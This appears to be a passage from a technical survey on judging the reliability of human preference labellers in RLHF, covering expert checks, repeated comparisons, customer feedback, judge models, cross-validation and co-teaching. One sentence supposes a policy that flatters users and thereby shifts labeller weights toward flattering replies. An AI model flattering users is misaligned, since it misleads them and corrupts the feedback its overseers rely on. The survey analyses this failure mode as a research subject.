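*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of checking preference labels. Either experts monitor the labels, or some items are repeated to see whether each person gives the same answer. In the paper's model, a labeller considers each comparison carefully with probability η, called commitment, and otherwise picks a reply at random. When labellers do consider a comparison carefully, they choose reply A with the same probability, p, as people in general.

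An expert's choices also vary, and q is the expert's chance of choosing A. The labeller and the expert then agree at a rate of

(1 + kη) / 2, where k is the average of 4(p − ½)(q − ½)

If p and q are both near one half, k is close to zero and even a fully committed labeller agrees with the expert only about half the time. Honest disagreement then looks much like carelessness. When the labeller answers the same comparison twice, the two answers agree at a rate of

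(1 + (1 − δ)η) / 2

where δ/2 is the chance that a careful person's two answers differ. From lower bounds on the error of each method, Liu, Wang and colleagues conclude that self-consistency has the advantage when 1 − δ is at least k.

Suppose that 70% of people, experts included, would choose the better reply in every pair, so k is 0.16. If a careful labeller contradicts an earlier answer 5% of the time, 1 − δ is 0.9. For a labeller with a commitment of 0.9, an estimate from 100 expert checks has a standard error of about 62 percentage points, which is too large to be useful. With 100 repeated comparisons, the standard error is about 6.5 points.

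On three of the four real datasets they examined, an expert would have to inspect between 100 and 500 answers per labeller to tell committed labellers from careless ones with reasonable confidence. The fourth had clearer preferences and needed far fewer. They consider checks on this scale infeasible for someone who labels 1,000 comparisons a week, since the experts could do the labelling themselves. But for some datasets the values of p came from a preference model, so these figures partly depend on a model's estimate of which comparisons are close.

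The method measures consistency, and a labeller can be consistently wrong. Someone who thinks the greeting is an insult will probably still think so the next day. In the three-labeller example, if each person's random slips vary from one occasion to the next, the experts repeat their own answers on 90.5% of items and the third labeller on 88.8%. These rates are so close that they give the developer little reason to prefer the experts, who are right 95% of the time, to the third labeller, who is right 78% of the time. But unlike agreement with the learner, they don't favour the person who shares the learner's error.

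Some careless labellers would also score well on consistency. Under the model, a labeller who isn't paying attention answers at random, but one who always answers "harmless" is perfectly consistent. So is anyone who remembers their earlier answer, or who asks the same chatbot twice and gets the same reply. A developer could expose some of these habits by changing the order of the two replies and leaving a long gap before repeating a comparison, but detecting a stable misunderstanding still requires information from someone else.

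### Customers' choices

A deployed system can supply that information through the people who use it. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, describe a system that trains a policy in rounds. In each round the labellers report how likely it is that one reply is better than another. The developer combines the reports, updates the policy and puts it into use, then learns which reply customers actually preferred. This realised preference, y, is either 1 or 0, and it determines each labeller's next weight:

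new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average of (report − y)²)

The yardstick is therefore the customers' choice, and the learner's prediction does not appear in the formula. With five labellers and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets α at about 0.12. A labeller with an average squared error of 0.05 ends with a weight of about 0.55, and one with an error of 0.25 ends with a weight of about 0.05, so the better labeller counts 11 times as much.

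Squared error also rewards honesty. Someone who thinks a reply has a 70% chance of being preferred expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for exaggerating to 100%. A labeller who wants influence should therefore report what they believe about customers' choices. If labellers disagree with customers about what makes a reply good, they gain by predicting the customers' choices instead of reporting their own judgement.

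Hao and Duan prove that the weighted average eventually does about as well as the best single labeller. Over T rounds with N labellers, its total squared error exceeds the best labeller's by at most 3√(T ln N / 2). For five labellers and 100 rounds, this limit is 0.27 per round, which is more than the entire error of a system that always answers 50% (0.25 per round). The guarantee is therefore too loose to be useful at this length, but the limit falls to about 0.03 per round after 10,000 rounds.

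Customers' choices are only partly independent of the policy, because it writes the replies they compare. They can't choose an answer it never produces, and they may share its errors. If a policy flatters its users and they like it, the weights will shift towards labellers who predict that customers will prefer flattering replies. Hao and Duan's simulation couldn't reveal this problem, because it generated both the labellers' preferences and the customers' choices at random. Hao and Duan also assumed that the developer learns the preferred reply for every prompt, whereas customers of a real product usually see one reply and may never comment on it.

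### A second model as judge

A second language model is the cheapest of these yardsticks, since it needs no extra human labels for most items. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use one to decide how much each human preference should count. They begin with a number β, called rationality, that multiplies the difference in score between two replies, as labeller sensitivity did in the reward model described earlier. Developers normally use the same β for every comparison. Here a judge model estimates the probability D that the labeller's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the method sets

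β = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(t − D)))

where t is a threshold and s controls how sharply β falls beyond it. With s at 10 and t at 0.5, for example, a choice with a D of 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with a D of 0.9 gets 0.02.

The earlier *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, 2024) also adjusted the Bradley-Terry model for how reliable a labeller was likely to be. Horter and colleagues object that it bases this estimate on the situation rather than the labeller's answer, so it would discount people who avoid a common mistake. In one well-known test, people read about a politically active woman called Linda and decide whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which can't be more probable than the first. Under the newer method, a labeller who chooses the first keeps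 a high β.

The weights can overturn a large majority. If three labels favour the biased answer for every one that favours the right answer, training will still score the right answer higher when its labels have more than three times the β of the others. If the judge is wrong about the labellers, the weights can overturn a correct majority in the same way.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to provoke cognitive biases, with simulated labels that favoured the biased answer by three to one. On the larger of two datasets, a model trained with a fixed β gave the right answer about 2% of the time, compared with 67.6% for a model trained with the judge's weights and 42.4% for the original model. When the simulated labels favoured the biased answer by five to one, a model trained with the judge's weights still gave the right answer 53.5% of the time. Because all the labels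 were simulated, these experiments don't show how often such biases affect real preference data.

The judge in the main test, Mistral-7B-Instruct, was not very independent of the learner, because the reward model started from Mistral-7B-v0.1, a model in the same family. The method also improved Qwen3-8B, which comes from another developer, from 45.8% to 60.0%. On the smaller dataset, the judge was GPT-5.2, which identified the more biased answer 98% of the time, but the test set had only 21 questions. Using a judge from another company is a sensible precaution, but it does not guarantee independence, because models from different developers also share many errors.

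The improvement over training with a fixed β depended heavily on how accurate the judge was on each type of bias. On the 21 types where the judge was more than 85% accurate, the share of right answers rose by over 80 percentage points. On the four types where it was less than 55% accurate, the gain was at most one point. A bad judge had little room to make things worse, because models trained with a fixed β were right only about 2% of the time overall. Horter and colleagues still find the absence of further harm on those four types somewhat reassuring.

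They also added random noise to the judge's scores and found that the weights still helped overall when the judge's accuracy fell from 83% to 57%. As in the tests of RIME, random noise is easier to handle than systematic error. A judge that shares the learner's error would be wrong on the same kind of item every time and would give less weight to the labellers who could correct that error.

Some of the judge's errors were systematic, and people corrected them. Before training, the researchers took 20 annotated examples of each type of bias and reversed the judge's scores for any type on which it tended to choose the wrong answer. Twenty examples can easily reveal a judge that is wrong 80% of the time. But a judge that is right 55% of the time has about a one-in-four chance of being wrong on most of the 20, and a developer who relied on that result would reverse a judge that was slightly better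 than chance. The check also has to cover the right types of bias. It would reveal a judge's misreading of the regional greeting only if someone had included posts with the greeting and knew what it meant.

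## Limits on what the model's own opinion can decide

A developer who can't afford enough gold items or repeated labels may still have to judge labellers partly by the learner's predictions. Several safeguards limit the harm. Most handle random mistakes well, but they differ greatly in how they handle errors that the learner shares with its labellers.

### Held-out predictions

Developers usually get held-out predictions by cross-validation. They split the items into, say, five parts and train five copies of the learner, each on a different four of the parts. Each copy then predicts the answers for the remaining part, so every item gets a prediction from a copy that never trained on that item's label.

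*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2021) uses held-out predictions to find wrong labels. The threshold for each answer is the average held-out probability of that answer across the items labelled with it. Suppose posts labelled "harmless" get an average probability of 80% for "harmless". A post labelled "harmful" is then likely to be mislabelled if its held-out probability of being harmless is at least 80%. Separate thresholds allow for a model that is generally more confident about one answer than another.

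Held-out predictions remove the agreement that comes from memory, which halved the gap between a good and a poor labeller in an earlier example. They don't remove an error that the learner has picked up from many labels. In another example, one prolific labeller wrongly marked 600 posts with the regional greeting as harmful, while forty people correctly marked 400 as harmless. If the labels are split into five parts and each copy of the learner trains on four of them, each copy sees about 480 wrong labels and 320 right ones, so all five learn the error. The developer could instead hold out all of one person's labels at a time. Without the prolific labeller's 600 labels, the learner would predict "harmless" for those posts, and the prolific labeller's labels would no longer match its predictions. But the forty would still score zero on their own posts, because the 600 wrong labels stay in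 the training data when any one of the forty is held out. If sixty people had supplied the wrong labels, ten each, the learner would still learn the error whichever person's labels were held out.

Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022), in *CROWDLAB*, combine held-out predictions with the labels that people gave. The learner becomes one more voter:

probability of an answer = (learner's weight × learner's probability + sum of each labeller's weight × probability) / (sum of all the weights)

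A labeller's vote gives the chosen answer a probability equal to the average rate at which labellers match the majority, and the other answers share the rest. The weights are

labeller's weight = 1 − (1 − agreement with other labellers) / (1 − b)

learner's weight = [1 − (1 − agreement with the majority vote) / (1 − b)] × √(labels per item)

where b is the score that someone would get by always giving the most common answer. The labellers' weights in this vote don't depend on the learner at all, which is a real protection. The learner's predictions do affect a separate score that Goh and colleagues use to rank labellers.

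The table applies these formulas to the example of two experts and a third labeller who shares the learner's error about the greeting, assuming the two answers are equally common. In the last row, a second labeller who shares the error replaces one of the experts.

| People and learner | Each expert | Each person who shares the error | Learner | Usual answer on posts with the greeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
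| Two experts, one who shares the error; learner trained on their majority votes | 0.66 | 0.50 | 1.65 | Right |
| Same people; existing learner that already makes the error | 0.66 | 0.50 | 1.08 | Wrong if the learner is at least 80% confident |
| One expert, two who share the error; learner trained on their majority votes | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.59 | Wrong |

Goh and colleagues trained their classifiers on majority votes, as in the first row, which works when most people are right about each kind of item. But their method accepts any trained classifier, and the second row shows that an existing learner can add its own error to the vote. In the last row, the learner's predictions are held out and its weight is high, but its answer is wrong because it learned the greeting from the people whose labels it is now supposed to check.

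Goh and colleagues tested CROWDLAB on photographs from CIFAR-10 that a large group of people had relabelled, taking the original labels as the truth. The main test used a subset built up from the least accurate labellers. With the weaker of two classifiers, the ten majority labels that CROWDLAB rated least reliable were wrong about 24 times as often as labels chosen at random. The figure was 19 for the classifier alone and 5 for a simple count of how many labellers agreed. Because real people made these mistakes, the test is more realistic than one with random errors. The classifiers had also trained beforehand on a much larger set of photographs, so they had knowledge that didn't come from these labellers. Goh and colleagues still warn that an overconfident classifier can make the labels look better than they are.

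Held-out accuracy can also mislead when new items differ from old ones. Beskorovainyi cites a product classifier that scored 97.4% on test items with existing labels but coded only 41.4% of spending correctly on new data from discount shops.

### Caution early in training

A learner's predictions are least reliable when training begins. Cheng and colleagues therefore gave RIME, their filter for disputed preference labels, two protections for that period. One is the warm start. Before any labels arrive, the simulated robot explores by seeking out unfamiliar states, such as new positions of its body, and earns

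exploration reward = log(distance from the k-th nearest state it has visited)

RIME first trains the reward model to predict a rescaled version of this reward. It then starts learning from labels with that model instead of a randomly initialized one.

The other protection is a tolerance that shrinks over time. Suppose the largest recent loss on an accepted label is 0.5 and the divergences have a standard deviation of 1. At first, RIME accepts a label if the reward model gives it a probability of at least about 2%. Once the tolerance reaches its minimum, the cut-off is about 14%. On the two-legged walker, the tolerance reaches its minimum after 60 of roughly 150 to 200 rounds of reward-model training.

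Cheng and colleagues tested the warm start and the filter separately. The table shows the walker's total reward and the success rate at pressing a button, both averaged over five runs.

| Version | Walker, 10% errors | Walker, 30% errors | Button, 10% errors | Button, 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 749 | 431 | 93.1% | 22.0% |
| Warm start only | 821 | 483 | 92.7% | 25.8% |
| Filter only | 688 | 457 | 97.2% | 64.7% |
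| Both | 909 | 741 | 99.9% | 80.0% |

On the walker with 10% errors, the filter without a warm start did worse than no filter. The difference is small compared with the variation between runs, but it is consistent with an untrained reward model rejecting good labels. The walker had far fewer labels than the button task, so the reward model had less chance to recover. The warm start may also help independently of filtering, because it reduces a drop in performance when the robot switches from exploring to learning from labels.

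The choice of signal for setting the tolerance also mattered. RIME uses the spread of the divergences. When Cheng and colleagues instead used disagreement among RIME's three reward models, the walker did worse. They suggest that this signal jumped with every new batch of questions and made the filter accept new labels too readily.

All of these tests used random errors. A filter that accepts nearly every label at first could still help with a shared error if most of the labels are right. In the three-labeller example, one round of equally weighted votes corrected the learner's mistake about the greeting, and early tolerance gives the learner a similar chance. If most labels repeat the error, however, the learner learns it during the tolerant period, and the filter then rejects labels that would correct it.

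Yamagata and colleagues' agent was also cautious, giving little weight to the judgements it made of labellers before it had learned much from the game's points. A developer who used a reward model's confidence to weight its judgements of labellers could make matters worse, because the model may be most confident on the items where many labellers taught it the same mistake.

### Several learners checking one another

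A model that chooses its own training labels can keep confirming a chance mistake. In *Co-teaching* (2018), Han, Yao and colleagues trained two neural networks at the same time and had each select low-loss labels for the other to learn from. The networks start from different random settings, so a wrong label that one has memorised may still have a high loss for the other.

*TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to preferences between clips of robot behaviour. It trained three reward models, with the first selecting labels for the second, the second for the third, and the third for the first. Each model passes on the 60% of labels in a batch that have the lowest loss. Different starting values and a different order of training items keep the three models from becoming too similar.

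TREND also uses one to three expert demonstrations of each task. The robot learns to imitate them before any labels arrive and continues to practise them during training. With 40% of the labels reversed at random, TREND succeeded more often than other methods given the same demonstrations. Its success rate was higher by nearly 40 points at pressing a button, 60 at opening a drawer and 70 at hammering. On the button task, cross-checking alone brought a large improvement, and adding a single demonstration brought more.

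This is strong evidence against random errors, but the selection rule can fail completely when many labellers make the same mistake. Suppose 1,000 posts have one label each and 200 of them contain the greeting. People who misread the greeting mark 140 of the 200 as harmful, and others correctly mark the remaining 60 as harmless. The other 800 posts have 40 random mistakes. Three models with different starting values would all learn that the greeting is harmful, because that is the more common label. The 60 correct labels and the 40 random mistakes would then have the highest loss, so a rule that drops the 400 highest-loss labels would remove all 100, including every correct label on a post with the greeting.

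TREND's test on the drawer task comes closer to systematic error, because a vision-language model, Gemini-1.5-Flash, supplied the preferences, and its mistakes were probably less random than reversed labels. As many as 40% of such labels can be wrong, yet TREND improved the success rate by more than 40 percentage points. The demonstrations may explain much of the improvement, because they teach the robot directly and don't depend on the labels.

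Tan and colleagues also used cross-checking in their remedy for self-rewarding language models. They train two copies of the model, have each copy attempt every problem eight times, and find the most common answer across all 16 attempts. Suppose one copy gives a wrong answer five times and the right one three times. On its own, it would reward the wrong answer. If the other copy gives the wrong answer twice and the right one six times, the right answer leads nine to seven overall. Each copy updates on a different half of the problems, which helps to keep their mistakes different.

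The reward also becomes less absolute:

reward = (1 − α) × share of attempts giving this answer + α × (1 for the most common answer, otherwise 0)

Here α is the pooled confidence in the most common answer. If ten attempts give the same wrong answer, four give the right one, and α is 0.6, the wrong answer gets a reward of 0.85 instead of 1 and the right answer gets 0.10 instead of 0. When confidence in the most common answer is low, the method also trains on fewer of the attempts that gave it.

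This raised average accuracy, as reported earlier, and also preserved more of the variety in the model's answers. After training, the model solved 52.8% of problems at least once in eight attempts, compared with 47.1% after training on a single model's most common answer.

The remedy works much less well when both copies are wrong. On problems where the pooled most common answer was incorrect, the average error in the reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.66 when every attempt counted, and selecting attempts reduced it only to 0.51. In a harder test on arithmetic problems, four copies reached 71.5%, above the 57.4% of a single self-rewarding model but far below the 93.2% reached with correct answers.

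The copies are also only partly independent, because they start from the same pretrained model. Their pooled answer was 4.9 percentage points more accurate than the average copy's answer partway through training, but only 2.1 points more accurate at the end. Using four or eight copies with the same total number of attempts made almost no difference to accuracy on the mathematics tests. A model from another developer, trained on other data, might add more than another copy.

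### Caps on the model's vote and labels from people only

Beskorovainyi suggests two safeguards for his product-coding system, in which a trained model votes alongside the labellers. The system could cap the model's voting weight below 2, the maximum for a labeller, or send a fixed share of items only to people. He tested neither, but simple arithmetic gives some idea of what they could do.

Suppose the learner joins the vote in the three-labeller example and all four voters have reached the maximum weight of 2. On about 81% of the posts with the greeting, both experts are right and the third labeller repeats the learner's error. The vote is tied at 4 to 4, so the system sends the post to a human adjudicator. If the learner's weight were capped at 1, the experts would win by 4 to 3. They would also win with any other cap below 2.

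A cap on the learner's vote works only if it is lower than the margin by which the people who are right outweigh those who share the error. With one expert and two people who share the error, the expert loses by 4 to 2 before the learner votes, so even a cap of zero would not help. A cap can therefore restore the human majority's verdict but can't improve on it. The learner also keeps an indirect influence, because labellers still gain or lose weight according to a result it helped decide.

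Reserving items for people gives the developer a cleaner comparison. If 100 of the 1,000 items go only to people, about 20 will contain the greeting. A plain majority of the two experts and the third labeller would contradict the learner on about 18 of those 20, but on average on fewer than one of the other 80. Anyone who sorted the disagreements by kind of item would notice the pattern, but someone would still have to check what the greeting means to find out who was right.

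The reserved labels are less effective if the developer only adds them to the training data. Suppose agreement-based weights let the third labeller decide the other 180 posts with the greeting, so 162 of those labels are wrong. Retraining would still favour the wrong answer unless each of the 18 correct labels from the reserved posts counted nearly nine times as much as an ordinary one. The reserve is therefore more useful for detecting an error than for correcting it, unless the developer acts on what it reveals. The reserve also depends on the labellers working without the model's suggestions.

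### When none of the learner's hypotheses fits

Most of the methods described so far treat a surprising answer as evidence against the labeller. Research on robots that learn from people suggests that the model may instead be unable to represent what the person wants. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) considers a robot arm whose user pushes it to correct its movement. The robot tries to infer the user's objective from the push, but it can choose only among objectives built from features it already represents, such as its distance from a table. If the user cares about something else, every objective the robot can choose is wrong.

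The standard formula for a person's choice of action, given an objective, is

chance of an action = e^(−β × cost of the action) / (sum of e^(−β × cost) over all possible actions)

β is the same rationality that Horter and colleagues adjusted for each comparison, applied here to costs instead of scores. Bobu and colleagues estimate it separately for each situation and treat a low value as a sign that the robot's list of objectives doesn't explain what the person is doing.

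Suppose there are three possible movements and two possible objectives, equally likely at first. Under the first objective, one movement costs 0 and the other two cost 2. Under the second, a different movement costs 0 and the other two cost 3. The person chooses the movement that costs more than 0 under both objectives.

| How the robot treats β | Probability of the objective under which the choice cost 2 |
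|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 88% |
| Either 0.1 or 2, equally likely at first | 52% |

When β is fixed, the robot draws a strong conclusion from an action that fits neither objective, only because the action fits one slightly less badly than the other. If the robot estimates β as well, the probability that β is low rises to 97%, and the robot learns almost nothing about the objective.

For physical corrections, the method estimates β from the user's effort:

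β is proportional to 1 / (effort the person used − least effort with the same effect on the known features)

Here effort is the squared size of the push. If someone pushes hard in a direction that hardly changes any feature the robot represents, most of the effort looks wasted, β is low and the robot changes its objective only slightly. In an experiment with people and a seven-jointed robot arm, this method reduced unintended learning, in which a robot changes parts of its objective that the user did not want to change. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) extended the approach to demonstrations.

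Estimating β is mathematically very close to estimating a labeller's sensitivity, as in the reward model described earlier. However, a low sensitivity applies to every item a person labels, while a low β applies only to a particular situation and may reflect a gap in the model. A labeller who knows the regional greeting would therefore keep full influence over posts that don't contain it.

The safeguard is still incomplete for labelling. A low β makes the learner ignore an answer it can't explain, which protects it from drawing a wrong conclusion but also stops it from learning from a correct answer. If the learner is wrong about the greeting and the experts' labels have a low β there, it stays wrong. The developer has to investigate the low value, for example by asking the labeller for an explanation or adding a feature that the model lacks. A labeller who makes the same mistake as the learner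 will fit its predictions well, so there will be no low β to prompt an investigation.

The pattern of disagreements can show which items to check. In the three-labeller example, each expert disagrees with the learner on 230 items. If general carelessness caused these disagreements, about 46 would fall on the 200 posts with the greeting. In fact 190 do, and the two experts nearly always give the same answer on those posts, which one careless person couldn't cause. The experts could still be wrong, since they could share a misunderstanding, but this pattern is a poor reason to lower their weights everywhere.

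### Checking agreements as well as disagreements

If a developer pays an expert to check only the disagreements, which seem the obvious choice, the expert will miss the errors that the learner and the labeller share. In the three-labeller example, the learner and the third labeller disagree on 60 items. The learner is right on 40 of them and the third labeller on 20, so the expert sides with the learner two times out of three. The expert never sees the 940 items on which the two agree, although 180 of those answers are wrong.

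Checking a random sample of the agreements would find the problem quickly. About 19% of them are wrong, so a sample of 20 would include at least one error about 98.6% of the time. If only 1% of the agreements were wrong, the developer would have to check about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding an error.

Checking only disagreements also inflates estimates of accuracy, because the developer counts every agreement as correct. If the checker is always right, the result is

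estimated accuracy = true accuracy + share of items on which both are wrong

| Comparison | Learner: true / estimated | Labeller: true / estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Learner and third labeller | 80% / 98% | 78% / 96% |
| Learner and one expert | 80% / 81% | 95% / 96% |

The estimate is nearly right for the expert, who shares few errors with the learner, but badly wrong for the labeller who already benefits from being scored by agreement. The audits of factual labels described earlier have the same weakness.

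A developer can avoid most of the expert checks without the bias by having the expert check all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements. Suppose the expert checks 60 of each, so each sampled agreement counts for about 16 items. The resulting estimate is on average equal to the learner's true accuracy of 80%, with a standard error of about five points, and it takes 120 checks instead of 1,000.

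Medical researchers faced the same problem in the 1990s when they evaluated new DNA-based tests for chlamydia. The older method, cell culture, missed some infections. When the new test was positive and the culture negative, researchers often ran another test and counted the patient as infected if that was positive too. This is called discrepant analysis. *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* (Hadgu, 1996) and *Bias in Discrepant Analysis* (Miller, 1998) criticised it as biased.

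The bias can arise even when the further test is perfect and the two original tests err independently. Suppose the new test detects 80 of 100 infected patients and culture detects 70. Both tests would detect 56 of these patients, the new test alone 24, and culture alone 14. The remaining six test negative on both, so nobody retests them, and the study counts only 94 infections. The new test's detection rate then appears to be 80 out of 94, or 85%, when it is really 80%. If the two tests tend to miss the same patients, the study misses more infections and the overestimate grows.

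Tan and colleagues give another reason to check answers that the learner approves. In an experiment on arithmetic problems, they used the true answers to fix some of a self-rewarding model's mistaken rewards. Without fixes, the model reached 57.6% accuracy. Fixing every failure to reward a correct attempt raised this to 74.8%. Fixing only 30% of the rewards it gave to wrong attempts did slightly better, at 75.4%, and fixing all of them raised accuracy to 96.0%.

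The checker must be as independent of the learner as the people who set gold answers. If the checker also misread the greeting, they would agree with the learner in all 60 cases where it disagreed with the third labeller, and the learner's estimated accuracy would be 100%. In medicine, the further test was often another DNA-based test, which could repeat the new test's false positives.
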